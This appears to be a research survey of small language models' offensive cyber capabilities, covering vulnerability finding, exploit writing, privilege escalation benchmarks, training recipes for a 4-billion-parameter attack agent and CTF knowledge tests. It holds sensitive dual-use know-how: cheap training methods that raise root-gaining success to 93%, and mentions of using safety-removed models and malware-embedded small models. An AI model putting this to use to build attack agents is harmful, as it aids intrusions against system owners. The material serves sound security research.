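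Results improved when Semgrep supplied only the faulty function. Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 attempts, without a hint about where the data came from. On OpenBSD, Opus explained the flaw fully in one of eight attempts, and Gemini missed it every time. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* says the models "still mostly failed" in this part, which is too harsh a description of the FreeBSD results. Semgrep's strictest grade required details that even the good answers left out.

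AISLE and Semgrep agree more than their headlines suggest. Both found that current models easily recognise the FreeBSD flaw in an isolated function but struggle with the OpenBSD one. Their results differ on whole files, where GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in three of three runs with AISLE's scanner and got partway in two of eight with Semgrep's plain prompt. The scanner's briefing, worked examples and review stage probably explain the difference. This supports AISLE's claim that the system is important, although AISLE built its scanner after the flaw was public and tuned it for this kind of memory error.

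Other tests also show that results depend on the set-up. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Vidoc Security ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding harness and reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus had missed the flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. GPT-5.4 failed all three times in Vidoc's test. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used 144 confirmed cases of a different flaw, in which a program lets users reach other people's data by changing an identifier. The recall of one large model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses.

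Mythos found only 20 of those 144, fewer than most of the other models. But Semgrep could run it only in Anthropic's own harness, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and scored it by a different method, so the result doesn't show that Mythos is weak. The result is another reason to be careful about ranking models by one kind of flaw.

### Repeats with smaller models

*System Over Model, Tested*, an independent test by clearbluejar, ran AISLE's scanner with GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B on about 50 files from the part of FreeBSD that contains the Mythos flaw. At first both models seemed to miss the flaw. A second run found it, but the scanner had also let through so many false alarms that the real flaw was hard to pick out. AISLE's test on the repaired file was too narrow to show this specificity problem.

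*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* also mentions an experiment by the hacker LiveOverflow, in which smaller models found the same flaws as larger ones if they had several tries. The experiment didn't measure false alarms, and each extra try can produce more of them. False alarms are less of a problem for an attacker than for a maintainer, who has to read every report. The attacker can discard any finding that doesn't lead to a working exploit, as long as the model or the attacker can build one.

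No published repeat of the FreeBSD test seems to use a model with fewer than ten billion parameters. The result is hard to predict from existing scores, since Qwen3 32B did worse with the scanner than the smaller GPT-OSS-20b. The test would be cheap, because the scanner is free to download and a model such as Qwen3.5-9B would run on an ordinary graphics card. To be useful, it would have to count every false alarm across a whole set of files, including those unrelated to the known flaw.

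## Writing exploits and gaining control of a machine

A model can correctly explain why a flaw is exploitable and still fail to write a working exploit, because the exploit has to run on a particular machine with every detail right. There is little evidence on how well small models write exploits. Researchers have much better measurements of privilege escalation, in which the attacker already has an ordinary account and often needs a few well-chosen commands rather than a new program.

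### Fluent answers that nobody ran

AISLE found that cheap models could recognise the FreeBSD flaw in an isolated function, and also asked them how to exploit it. Fort told seven models which of the usual protections were missing and asked whether an attacker could use the flaw. All seven said yes and named a suitable general technique. Fort graded the answers from B to A, with the B going to GPT-OSS-20b, which had invented some of the system functions in its plan. Fort also gave the models credit for recognising two missing protections that the prompt had already identified.

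Mythos's attack code takes up more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw lets in only about 304 at a time, so Mythos spread the code over 15 network requests. Fort next set the models a harder problem by describing this limit and asking how they would get round it. None proposed splitting the code this way, but several suggested other approaches. Fort thought DeepSeek R1's was arguably more practical than Mythos's, but AISLE hadn't tried it, and he conceded that the details might not work.

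Nobody ran any of the answers, and code that calls an invented function can look correct but fail when run. Fort suspects that open models can reason about exploitation but can't yet invent an unusual way to deliver an attack, and that giving them tools would narrow the gap. Both ideas are plausible but untested. Like AISLE's detection tests, these tests included no model known to have fewer than ten billion parameters.

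*PentestEval* (2025) found a wide gap between exploits that run and exploits that work. It tested only larger models, which received explicit information about a weakness and had to write the exploit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.26 for exploits that achieved their intended effect. Claude 3.7 scored 0.90 for command-line exploits that ran, but only 0.11 overall for exploits that worked. In one case, an exploit needed twelve parameters and GPT-4o supplied four.

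### Exploit-writing tests that include a small model

*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) tested 17 models, including Qwen3-8B, on writing exploits from descriptions of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. GPT-5.2 compared each answer with a published exploit and scored it on eight criteria. Qwen3-8B did poorly, especially on aiming at the right target and on reproducibility, though smaller models held up better on whether their logic could be verified. The scores are GPT-5.2's judgments of exploit quality and can't be read as solve rates.

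In an older experiment, *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) asked models to write working exploits for five software security exercises, which they had rewritten so that models couldn't simply repeat familiar solutions. No model, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, succeeded on any of them, although GPT-4o's attempts contained few errors.

Little else seems to have been published on small models and exploit writing. In the CTF results, even the somewhat larger Qwen3-14B solved hardly any binary exploitation challenges, which may mean that smaller models would also do poorly. This evidence is too thin to support a useful estimate, and nobody appears to have measured a current small model's solve rate on exploits for ordinary software flaws.

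### TrustedSec's web-application test

In *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath (2026), of the security company TrustedSec, tested six models running on local hardware. The target was Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop for teaching web security. Each model made 100 attempts at each of eight challenges, 4,800 runs in all. The models had one tool for sending web requests, another for encoding text, and 5 to 10 turns per attempt. The harness had no memory management or planning.

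Pass rates ranged from 85.4% for Qwen3 32B to 98.5% for Gemma 4 31B, well above the 60–70% that McGrath had expected. But the smallest of the six models has 24 billion parameters. McGrath dropped three smaller models, IBM's Granite 4 3B, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-20b, because they couldn't call the tools reliably. GPT-OSS-20b has managed tool calls in other harnesses, so the set-up may partly explain its failure here.

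The high pass rates also somewhat overstate the models' ability, because all six had prior knowledge of Juice Shop and some prompts gave step-by-step instructions. The scoring code looked for expected text in the server's response without checking how the model had obtained it. One challenge required cracking a weak secret and forging a login token. The models passed it 98.5% of the time, nearly always by breaking in another way and using the genuine token they received. On a stricter version, one model passed 85% of its runs. McGrath then decoded the tokens and found that no model had performed the intended attack in any of 681 runs. The tools couldn't produce the signature the attack required, and McGrath removed that version from the results.

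Models could produce a standard trick for getting past the login page but couldn't build up an attack in which each request depended on the last response. Qwen3.5 27B failed all 256 attempts at three challenges that required extracting data from the shop's database step by step, and McGrath then removed those challenges. McGrath thinks the bare harness was partly responsible for the failures. Claude Code, with a much fuller harness and a stronger model, solved all the challenges in under ten minutes.

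In one of the eight scored challenges, a login page rejected badly formatted email addresses. Qwen3 32B passed only 62% of its runs because it kept sending the same broken input instead of acting on the error message. In another challenge, which needed one obscure file-access trick, scores ran from 37% to 100%. According to McGrath, a model either knows the trick or doesn't, and can't find it by trial and error.

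### Twelve ways to take over a Linux machine

Researchers at TU Wien, a university in Vienna, have run two studies on the same set of 12 privilege escalation scenarios. In each one, the model starts with an ordinary account on a Linux machine and has to gain control of root, the account that can do anything. Every machine has one planted weakness:

- Three have programs or permissions that give ordinary users too much power.
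- Three have problems with the root password, such as reuse or an obvious choice.
- Three have passwords or keys left in files or in the record of past commands.
- Two have scheduled tasks that run with root's rights and that an ordinary user can influence.
- One lets the user start containers, which are isolated environments sharing the machine's core software, in a way that can expose the whole machine.

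These are standard misconfigurations, and a model doesn't need to find an unknown bug or attack a program's memory. In earlier research, a professional penetration tester solved 9 of the scenarios unaided and 11 with hints.

### Six ways in which small models fail

Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, began by reading records of attempts by Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4-turbo. They identified six recurring failures in the small models:

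1. They chained several programs into one long command that was invalid or returned nothing.
2. They called tools that the harness didn't have.
3. They had no plan. GPT-4-turbo started by surveying the machine, while Llama 3.1 8B tried commands at random.
4. They repeated themselves, so a few commands used up most of a run.
5. They ignored output, even when it already contained what they needed.
6. They didn't know certain exploitation techniques, even when asked about them directly.

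Only the last of these is clearly a lack of factual knowledge. The others are mostly procedural, including the failure to correct mistakes, which matters a great deal on long tasks.

Probst and colleagues then added five techniques to the harness, without training the models further. The first made the model extract the important facts and reason step by step before choosing a command. The second, reflection, used a separate request to analyse the latest output. The third shortened the history by keeping every past command but only the most recent output. The fourth was a checklist of 47 commands for surveying a machine. The fifth, retrieval, looked up relevant passages in two public collections of privilege escalation techniques.

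In some runs the model also received a one-line hint about where to look, such as a warning that certain programs might have unsafe permissions. The hints didn't include instructions for exploiting anything.

### What hints and techniques added

Each model attempted each scenario three times, with up to 40 rounds per attempt, and a scenario counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The table shows how many of the 12 scenarios each model solved.

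| Model | No help | Hints only | Techniques only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| WhiteRabbitNeo 7B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 8 | Not reported | Not reported |

For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the score rose from 8% to 17% with the techniques, and to 67% when hints were added. Probst and colleagues used a version of Llama without its safety training after the original refused some requests. WhiteRabbitNeo had cybersecurity training but often timed out, so its lower score is weak evidence of whether that training helped.

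The two small models matched GPT-4o by solving eight scenarios, but they received both hints and techniques, while GPT-4o received only hints. With the same help as the small models, even the cheaper GPT-4o mini solved nine. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model and is no longer close to the best available.

To find out which techniques mattered, Probst and colleagues tried every distinct combination on Llama 3.1 8B, always with hints. Some of the results were:

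| Techniques switched on | Solved, of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2 |
| Checklist | 2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 5 |
| Shortened history | 6 |
| Reflection | 6 |
| Reflection and retrieval | 7 |
| Reflection, retrieval and step-by-step reasoning | 8 |
| The same three plus the checklist | 6 |
| All five | 8 |

All ten of the best combinations included reflection, a step in which the model works out what the last command revealed. Small models often fail to do this on their own. Adding retrieval to reflection raised the total by one scenario, a first sign that looked-up facts help less here than better use of what is already on screen. Retrieval can't be judged alone, because the retrieved passages reached the model only through the reflection step. When the team put the passages directly into the request for the next command, the model more often tried to use tools that the machine didn't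 have.

Differences of one or two scenarios could easily be chance. The best three-technique combination succeeded in eight scenarios, but three of those succeeded in only one of three runs, and fewer than half of the 36 runs succeeded overall. The ablation also covers only one model.

### Finding the weakness and using it

Probst and colleagues conclude that small models have more trouble finding vulnerabilities than exploiting them. With the techniques in place, both models went from solving two scenarios to solving eight when given a hint about where to look. Without hints, no model, including GPT-4o, solved any of the three scenarios with credentials left in files, even though human testers routinely check for such credentials.

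I would qualify that conclusion because, in the hints-only column, Qwen2.5 7B gained no scenarios and Llama 3.1 8B gained one. If discovery had been the only obstacle, a hint alone should have helped more. The small models located the weakness in seven of the 12 scenarios but then did not pursue it or failed to exploit it. GPT-4o, by contrast, went from five scenarios to eight with hints alone. So a small model in a plain harness has trouble both finding and exploiting weaknesses, and discovery becomes the main limit only after the harness helps it use what it finds.

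To discover a weakness, a model must both come across it and recognise it. In one scenario, every model's own output listed the program it needed, but the models focused on common, harmless programs instead, so a longer search wouldn't have solved the problem.

Hints could also mislead the models. One hint mentioned a periodic backup script, and every model searched for a file called "backup". In another scenario, Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified the misconfigured program but refused to use it because it took the hint as advice not to trust the program.

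An attacker without a human adviser could get similar hints from free programs that scan a machine for likely weaknesses. Probst and colleagues suggest adding such a scanner to the harness but didn't test it. Until somebody does, the better estimate of what these two models achieve is 17% by themselves and 67% when something else narrows the search.

### Training a 4-billion-parameter specialist

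The second study, *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026), changed the model instead of the harness. It gave Qwen3 4B two stages of security training on practice machines, which a program generated with varying passwords, file names and weaknesses.

The first stage was imitation. A much larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, attacked practice machines, and Qwen3 4B learned to reproduce 2,000 of its successful sessions. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the small model attacked practice machines itself and received a reward after each attempt:

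- +1 for gaining root, or −1 for failing
- up to 0.1 extra for succeeding quickly
- −0.05 if it ever made an invalid tool call

The lowest reward for a success was 0.95 and the highest for a failure was −1, so the model could never gain by sacrificing success for speed. Each machine held a random secret that only root could read, which allowed success to be checked automatically.

In the final test, every model had ten runs on each of the 12 scenarios, with no hints about the particular weakness. The table shows the share of each model's 120 runs that gained root within 20 rounds.

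| Model | Success within 20 rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, as released | 9.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, as released | 30.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, as released | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 14B, as released | 51.7% |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, as released | 80.8% |
| Qwen3 4B after both stages | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (the teacher) | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |

Because Claude Opus 4.7 solved everything and guessing scores almost nothing, these percentages are also each model's retention relative to Claude. Training raised Qwen3 4B from 41% to 93%, far more than extra size did in the same family. The 8-billion-parameter model scored below the 4-billion one, possibly because the 4B version is a later release.

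When limited to five rounds, the trained model scored 78.3% and Claude scored 66.7%. This lead is not very surprising, because the training rewarded speed on exactly this kind of task and a model can issue several commands in one round. In one successful run, the trained model issued nine commands in its first round.

Training also made the model less dependent on its prompt. In a separate set of runs, Qwen3 4B as released scored 42.1% with a detailed prompt and 21.7% with one that only stated the task and its rules. The fully trained model scored between 88.3% and 91.7% whichever prompt it was given. A low score for a small model as released may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

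The two training stages cost about $121 in rented computing time, not counting collecting the teacher's sessions or running the experiments that led to the final recipe. The finished model takes up about 8 GB.

### Keeping the answers out of the training data

A specialist model could score well by memorising the test, so Normann and colleagues removed the benchmark's own passwords, file paths and vulnerable programs from the lists that the practice generator drew on. They also scanned every training session for those details and rejected any with a match. A later audit found no matches.

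They also chose between versions of the model using a separate set of practice machines whose details didn't overlap with the training set. They ran the 12 benchmark scenarios only after those choices were final, so they couldn't have accidentally tuned the recipe to the benchmark.

Even with this guard, the model had practised the type of weakness involved in ten of the 12 scenarios, although the details were new. The guard also can't remove anything that Qwen3 4B read before this training began, and the benchmark had been public since 2024. However, Qwen3 4B as released would have had the same advantage, so earlier exposure can't easily explain the improvement.

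### What the small model learned from its teacher

Normann and colleagues varied whether the teacher received the solution in advance or had to find it, and whether the sessions kept its full reasoning, a shortened form or none. The table shows success on the separate practice machines after training by imitation alone, with 500 runs for each version.

| Reasoning kept | Teacher had the solution | Teacher had to find it |
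| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Short | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Full | 65.2% | 73.2% |

The best student came from a teacher that did not have the answer, even though that teacher's sessions were longer and messier. A teacher that has the solution goes almost directly to it, so it rarely shows how to explore a machine or recover from a dead end, skills the student needs when it works on a new machine alone. This is some of the best evidence that a 4-billion-parameter model can learn procedural skill, at least within a narrow area.

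The choice of reward mattered more as training went on. Four versions of the reward led to similar peak success rates of 87–90% on the practice machines, up from 76% after imitation. After 1,000 training steps, all four rates had fallen, although success on the training machines stayed high. The largest fall, from 90% to 75%, came with a bonus for using fewer rounds. Models trained with that bonus often tried familiar exploits before seeing any evidence that these would work. Normann and colleagues finally chose a reward based on elapsed time instead of rounds, and used the model from step 300.

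### The withheld scenario

Normann and colleagues deliberately left the type of weakness in the container scenario out of the practice machines. The trained model solved this scenario in 2 of 10 runs and the other 11 scenarios in every run. Gemma 4 31B, without any training for the task, solved the container scenario in all 10 runs.

In each failed run, the small model found that it had permission to start containers. It usually became root inside one but failed to use that access to take control of the host machine, then spent its remaining rounds repeating similar commands and trying passwords. Raising the limit from 20 rounds to 60 increased its score only to 3 of 10.

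Qwen3 4B found the weakness but couldn't complete the attack, whereas Probst and colleagues saw finding weaknesses as the main problem. Normann and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 4B lacked specific knowledge about containers that Gemma had picked up in its original training. If so, the model failed because it was missing a fact, even though its procedure was otherwise very reliable. However, this is only one scenario, and Gemma might also have been better at working out the attack because it is nearly eight times larger.

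The test leaves out other situations that a real attacker would face. Every machine was exploitable, so the 93.3% doesn't show whether the model would sensibly give up on a secure one. The model already had an account on each machine, and the test didn't penalize noisy or repeated attempts.

### Why the two baselines can't be compared

Without extra help, the models scored 8% in the first TU Wien study and 40.8% in the second, on the same scenarios. Almost everything else changed between the studies, so the fivefold increase doesn't show how much small models improved.

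| | Probst and colleagues | Normann and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models at the baseline | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
| Runs per scenario | 3 | 10 |
| Scoring | Solved in any run | Share of all runs |
| Rounds allowed | 40 | 20 |
| Text the model could hold | About 8,000 tokens | About 32,000 tokens |
| Proof of success | Root access or the root password | A secret only root can read |

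Scoring by the best of three attempts favoured the first study. Under that scoring, Qwen3 4B would have got between about 41% and 79% (1 − 0.592³), depending on how evenly its successes were spread across the scenarios, which is still far above 8%. The difference therefore comes from the model, the harness, the prompt and the amount of text the model could process at once, and the two studies don't show how much each contributed.

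Before-and-after comparisons within each study are much more reliable than comparisons between the studies. Running the trained Qwen3 4B in the first study's harness, with reflection and retrieval, would help test whether looked-up information lets it succeed in the container scenario.

### Hackphyr in simulated networks

Controlling one machine is often only the start of an attack. In *Hackphyr*, Rigaki, Catania and Garcia (2024) trained Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to move through a simulated company network, find a particular piece of data and copy it out. The model chose from five types of action, such as scanning a network or exploiting a service, and specified the target. Any valid exploit action succeeded automatically, so the test measured planning but not exploit writing.

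The training examples included actions that GPT-4 had taken in the smallest scenario. The other two scenarios were new to the model. The hardest had three separate networks and needed at least eight correct steps. Some runs had a simulated defender that ended the attack if it detected suspicious repetition. The table gives the share of runs won within 100 steps.

| Agent | Small | Larger | Three networks | Small, defended | Larger, defended | Three networks, defended |
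| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choices | 41% | 31% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Zephyr-7B, as released | 30% | 24% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Hackphyr | 94% | 89% | 50% | 60% | 44% | 23% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 82% | 83% | 53% | 36% |

Zephyr-7B as released did worse than random choice in all three undefended scenarios, much like the small models in the DefenderBench network game, and many of its actions were invalid. After training, Hackphyr retained 90% of GPT-4's advantage over the random agent in the small scenario, 84% in the larger one and 59% with three networks. This decline with difficulty resembles the pattern in CTFs. GPT-4 is an old model, and comparing Hackphyr with a current large model would probably lower all three figures.

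Much of the improvement came from learning the rules of the simulation. When Rigaki and colleagues removed the examples of useful actions from the training data and kept those of merely valid ones, the share of invalid actions in the larger scenario with no defender fell from 44% to 18%, but the model never won.

*Building Adaptative and Transparent Cyber Agents with Local Language Models* (Rigaki, Catania and Garcia, 2025), the journal version, describes Hackphyr as better than every baseline agent. In the 2024 figures, however, a simple trial-and-error learner with no language model won 78% of runs in the small defended scenario and 71% in the larger one, well ahead of Hackphyr. The learner had 50,000 practice runs and network addresses that never changed, and it won no runs with three networks. *AI Attackers in Your Pocket*, a summary by Stratosphere IPS, the group behind Hackphyr, adds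 that failed runs often got stuck listing services repeatedly. Repetition was also one of the six kinds of failure in the first TU Wien study.

### Very small models and compromised machines

Two 2026 studies looked at whether malicious software on a compromised machine could use a small model instead of a human operator. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on 55 tasks against a deliberately vulnerable target, and the model completed 6 (10.9%). It succeeded on the same two services in each of three runs. The paper acknowledges that the software around the model might have succeeded on both without it. The model ran on the attacker's side, so the test doesn't show how it would perform on a victim's machine.

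Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, tested seven models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters on two short coding tasks. In its best configuration, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder produced working code within five tries 99.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the task and programming language. Those tasks specified what the code should do, whereas You and colleagues' model had to choose its own next step and failed 49 times out of 55.

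## How far hacking tasks depend on remembered facts

The argument's second premise is that hacking depends mainly on procedural skill, and that the facts it requires are either common or visible on the target. The cleanest test would give a small model only the facts it lacks, then count how many more tasks it completes. Nobody seems to have run this exact test, so the closest evidence comes from quizzes on hacking techniques, experiments that gave models notes or solutions, and small models with extra training on security texts.

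### CTFKnow: recognising a technique and recalling it

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTFKnow, a quiz that measures technical knowledge separately from the ability to solve challenges. The team collected over 10,000 CTF write-ups and kept 1,084 that were detailed, described the challenge and didn't rely on images. GPT-4 extracted up to two pieces of knowledge from each write-up, and each piece consisted of a situation, a method that works in it and an example. A different model filtered out poor results, which left 1,996 pieces. The team checked 323 of these by hand and found slight errors in two.

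Two questions tested each piece of knowledge. One described the situation and offered four possible methods, and the other asked the same thing without the options. GPT-4 Turbo graded the open-ended answers and accepted only those that would work without changes.

| Model | With options | Without options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.9% | 51.9% |
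| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2% | 35.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79.2% | 30.4% |
| Five student players, on a sample | 63.3% | 32.7% |

CTFKnow has no results for small models. The smallest model of known size is Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture of experts with about 47 billion parameters in total. Still, both Mixtral and Llama 3 70B fall further behind GPT-4o when the questions come without answer options. Mixtral's score is 86% of GPT-4o's with options (after subtracting 25% for guessing) and 60% without them. For Llama 3 70B, the figures are 98% and 73%.

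Ji and colleagues conclude that models know the techniques but struggle to match them to a situation. That is plausible, but a model that can pick the right technique from a list of four may not be able to recall it unprompted. A low score on the open questions could therefore reflect poor recall or poor matching.

Scores on the open questions also fell as the original challenges got harder. GPT-4o correctly answered nearly 80% of the questions from the easiest challenges and about 45% of those from the hardest. Hard challenges may use rarer techniques, in which case the premise would hold better for beginners' puzzles than for professional ones.

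### What notes and better tools added

Ji and colleagues then built CTFAgent, a harness around GPT-4 Turbo with two additions. One looks up notes taken from the write-ups, first when the model reads a challenge's code and again when it proposes an attack. The other improves the tools by letting the model keep a connection to a server open, providing a better decompiler (a program that turns compiled software back into readable code) and giving tips on how to use them.

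They tested the harness with each addition removed. In the table, "right approach" includes the challenges that the model went on to solve.

| Set-up | InterCode-CTF, right approach (of 100) | InterCode-CTF, solved (of 100) | NYU CTF Bench, solved (of 200) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes and tools | 82 | 73 | 18 |
| Tools only | 76 | 59 | 13 |
| Notes only | 69 | 61 | 8 |
| Earlier harnesses | 48 | 39 | 8 |

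On the high-school challenges in InterCode-CTF, the model solved 14 fewer without the notes and 12 fewer without the tools. Without the notes, it found the right approach almost as often (76 times instead of 82) but completed far fewer attacks. It often identified the kind of flaw but lacked a detail needed to exploit it. This counts against the premise, since even a large model solved about a quarter more of these easy puzzles with notes. On the harder NYU challenges, however, adding only the notes did not improve on the earlier result.

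The notes included example attacks, so they may have supplied more than facts. They probably didn't just contain finished solutions, though, since CTFAgent solved 19 of 46 challenges in picoCTF 2024, a new competition. An earlier harness solved 12. CTFAgent ranked in the top 24% of nearly 7,000 teams.

Many failures had little to do with hacking knowledge. In records from the earlier harnesses, models lacked software libraries they needed and couldn't debug their own scripts. Most of CTFAgent's failures on InterCode-CTF came from running out of rounds.

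### Written solutions as hints

Zhuo and colleagues tested a stronger form of help by having six models attempt the 658 CTF-Dojo challenges with and without a written solution in the prompt. They removed the flags from these solutions and told the models to use them only as inspiration. The last column converts the change in solve rate into a number of challenges.

| Model | Without hints | With hints | Relative gain | Extra challenges |
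| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 46.4% | 28% | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0% | 39.7% | 20% | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 30.4% | 33.9% | 12% | 23 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.9% | 32.5% | 36% | 57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.2% | 24.3% | 41% | 47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.9% | 21.1% | 64% | 54 |

The paper's largest relative gain, 64%, was for Qwen3-14B, the smallest model tested. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, the teacher models for CTF-Dojo, gained 12% and 36%. Qwen3-14B's relative gain is large mainly because its starting score was low, and the number of challenges solved rose more for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

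These averages understate how much a hint helps, because only 150 of the 658 challenges had a matching solution. If nothing changed on the other 508, Qwen3-14B solved 54 more of the 150 with a match, or 36%.

A written solution usually names the flaw, explains the technique and gives the steps in order, so it can supply a missing fact or a missing plan. The results across models suggest that the hints supplied plans more than facts. If the hints had mainly replaced facts that smaller models lack, the number of challenges solved should have risen much more for Qwen3-14B than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which presumably remembers more. But weaker models may also be worse at using hints, which would hide a larger gap in their knowledge.

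An experiment could separate knowledge of a technique from the ability to plan the steps. In some runs, the models would get a reference page on the technique that doesn't mention the challenge. In others, they would get an outline of the steps without technical details. The experiment should include small models, because all six in this test have at least ten billion parameters.

### Small models trained on security texts

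If missing facts were the main obstacle, training a small model on security texts should make it noticeably better at hacking. Several groups have trained such models but have tested them mostly with written questions rather than hacking tasks.

*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) presents CyberPal 2.0, a family of models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The models learned from security questions whose answers a larger model had rewritten as step-by-step reasoning, in formats designed with experts. The table compares the two small versions with the standard Qwen3 models of the same size.

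| Test | Qwen3-4B | CyberPal 4B | Qwen3-8B | CyberPal 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberMetric, general security facts | 87.4% | 87.8% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| CTI-MCQ, knowledge of attackers and their methods | 61.9% | 69.7% | 63.1% | 75.2% |
| CTI-RCM, classifying the weakness behind a described vulnerability | 50.0% | 81.2% | 63.3% | 86.0% |
| Average of nine tests | 65.2% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 80.4% |

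The training hardly changed the CyberMetric scores because they were already high. GPT-OSS-120b scores 92.6% on the same questions. Assuming guessing earns 25%, Qwen3-4B as released achieves 92% of GPT-OSS-120b's margin over guessing. This supports part of the premise, since it suggests that a 4-billion-parameter model already knows most of the security facts that a general exam covers.

The biggest gain in the table is on CTI-RCM, where the model is given the description and has to apply a standard classification to it. Levi and colleagues also varied the training data for the 4B model. Leaving out the documents retrieved to support the answers lowered its average score by 1.6 points, and replacing the expert formats with general ones lowered it by 2.6 points. The structure of the reasoning therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the added evidence.

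None of these nine tests involves attacking anything. Levi and colleagues trained the models for defensive work and deliberately left out offensive skills, so the results can't show whether a model that gains 14 points on written tests also gets better at breaking into a machine.

Foundation-Sec-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Cisco trained further on security texts, leaves the same question open because it doesn't seem to have a published score on live hacking tasks. Vijay and colleagues, who also work at Cisco, say that models of this kind can't act on their knowledge in real software environments, but this is an assertion rather than a test result.

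Probst and colleagues ran one of the few live comparisons. WhiteRabbitNeo 7B, a model trained for security work, did no better unaided than general models of similar size, but the comparison was inconclusive.

Larger models, including Amazon's Nova Premier, show a similar gap between what they know about security and what they can do with it. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports scores above 70% on security knowledge tests and examines whether models can apply that knowledge.

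So general security knowledge isn't enough to make a model a good hacker. Hacking could still require rare facts, because these exams mostly ask about common ones. Security texts also teach procedures as well as facts. The training data for *RedSage* (2026), another security model, includes tool manuals and accounts of penetration tests.

### What the privilege-escalation studies imply

In the first TU Wien study, reflection helped more than retrieval. This supports the premise, because reflection adds no outside facts. Probst and colleagues attribute the small models' failure to act on hints to missing penetration-testing knowledge, but given how much reflection helped, that is at most part of the explanation. They also note that Linux privilege escalation has been well documented for decades, so it is an easy case for the premise.

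Normann and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model usually failed in the withheld container scenario, which counts against the premise. But it reliably exploited programs that were not among the 24 in its practice set for that type of weakness, either because it remembered how to misuse them or because it worked out how on the machine.

These results are compatible because an attack can consist almost entirely of procedure and still fail if the model doesn't know one fact. The average share of facts in a task therefore matters less than whether the model can succeed without the fact it lacks.

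### Facts that the target doesn't show

Exploiting version-specific flaws is the clearest case of a task that depends on remembered facts, because a version number alone doesn't reveal the flaws. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities has more than 300,000 entries, and most of them probably appear in training text only a few times. A small model without internet access will usually have to rediscover such a flaw or try another approach.

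A model that correctly identifies a memory error may still need to know how the operating system arranges memory and which protections it uses before it can exploit the error. It can discover some of this by experiment, but a failed attempt may crash the target. The container scenario may be a milder example of the same problem.

Remembered facts probably also matter for finding the Nginx flaws that larger models found more often than VulnLLM-R did, and for using the obscure file-access trick in TrustedSec's web test.

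An attacker can supply many of the facts a small model lacks without switching to a larger one. A vulnerability catalogue and a set of manuals fit on a laptop, and the model can search them offline. It would then depend less on memory, provided it searches when it needs to and can use the results.

### Memorised solutions to public challenges

A model that remembers a published solution from its training can look skilled on a benchmark without knowing anything that helps it with a new target.

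*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested three large models on five competitions that were still running, so no solutions were public. The success rate was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, whose challenges date from 2017 to 2023. The new challenges may simply have been harder.

To control for difficulty, Lee and colleagues reran the NYU challenges with an instruction not to use pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the challenge. Across two models, solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a drop of 3.9 percentage points with a margin of error of about 5 if the two sets of runs are treated as independent. They attribute much of this drop to remembered solutions, but the instruction could also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge.

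*AICrypto* (2025) found that models did no better on 85 cryptography challenges with official solutions online than on 65 without, and tended to do worse. However, players may have posted unofficial solutions to some of the 65.

Models rarely seem to reproduce a flag from memory. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,435 attempts by six large models. Depending on the benchmark, 62% to 87% of the flags recovered came from a demonstrated attack. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning, and human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 of these flags and remembered 9.

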